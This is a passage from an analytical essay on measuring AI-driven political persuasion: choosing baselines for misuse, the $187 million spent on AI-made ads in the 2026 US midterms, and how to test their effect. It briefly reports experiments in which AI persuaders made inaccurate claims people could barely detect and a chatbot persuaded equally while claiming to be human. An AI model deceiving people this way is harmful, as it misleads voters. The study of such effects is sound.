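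The right row for measuring misuse depends on who is using the AI. For a campaign that would otherwise have sent canvassers, the relevant figure is 5.9 points. For a campaign that would have run ads, AI should be compared with its best ad, because campaigns already choose their ads carefully. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments in which US campaigns had tested 617 ads. A foreign influence operation with too few fluent speakers might have had no conversations without AI. The right baseline would then be no message, and the full 13 points would count for each person who would listen. As with cyber attacks, a trial that compares one AI conversation with one human conversation would miss the increase in volume.

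None of these figures distinguishes misuse from honest argument, because true and false claims can both move someone five points. In the contest with human experts, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people could barely tell when a persuader was making things up. A study of misuse should therefore also test whether people come away with false beliefs.

### $187 million of AI-made ads

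Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 US midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024 (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). The ratio is so large because the 2024 total was at most about $62,000. Spending rose quickly in the final weeks. On 6 October, Ridout and Franz reported $80 million of spending on almost 170 ads (2026, *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*). Ten days later, Greenwood reported at least $137 million and a tally of 220 ads (2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*).

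These totals measure how much campaigns used AI, not how many votes it gained them. At $100 per persuaded voter, $187 million would buy about 1.9 million votes, and at $7 it would buy 26 million. AI couldn't be credited with all of those votes, because campaigns would probably have spent much of the money on other ads anyway. If the AI-made ads were exactly as persuasive as the ones they replaced, AI saved the campaigns some production costs but gained them no votes. If they were 10% more persuasive, AI added about a tenth of the votes that the replaced ads would have won.

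Election results can't easily show how well the ads worked either. About 90% of the AI-made ads came from groups affiliated with the Republicans, and campaigns tend to spend most where the race is close. Districts with many AI-made ads would therefore differ from districts with few in other ways that affect the vote. Rogelberg reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure. That is a problem for honesty, but labels might not have made the videos less persuasive. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, the chatbot was equally persuasive whether it called itself a human or an AI.

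Ten days before the vote, Dale Leal (2026) wrote in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that the ads' effect on the election was not yet known. A campaign could have measured part of that effect by making one version of an ad with AI and one without, then randomly choosing which version each online viewer saw.
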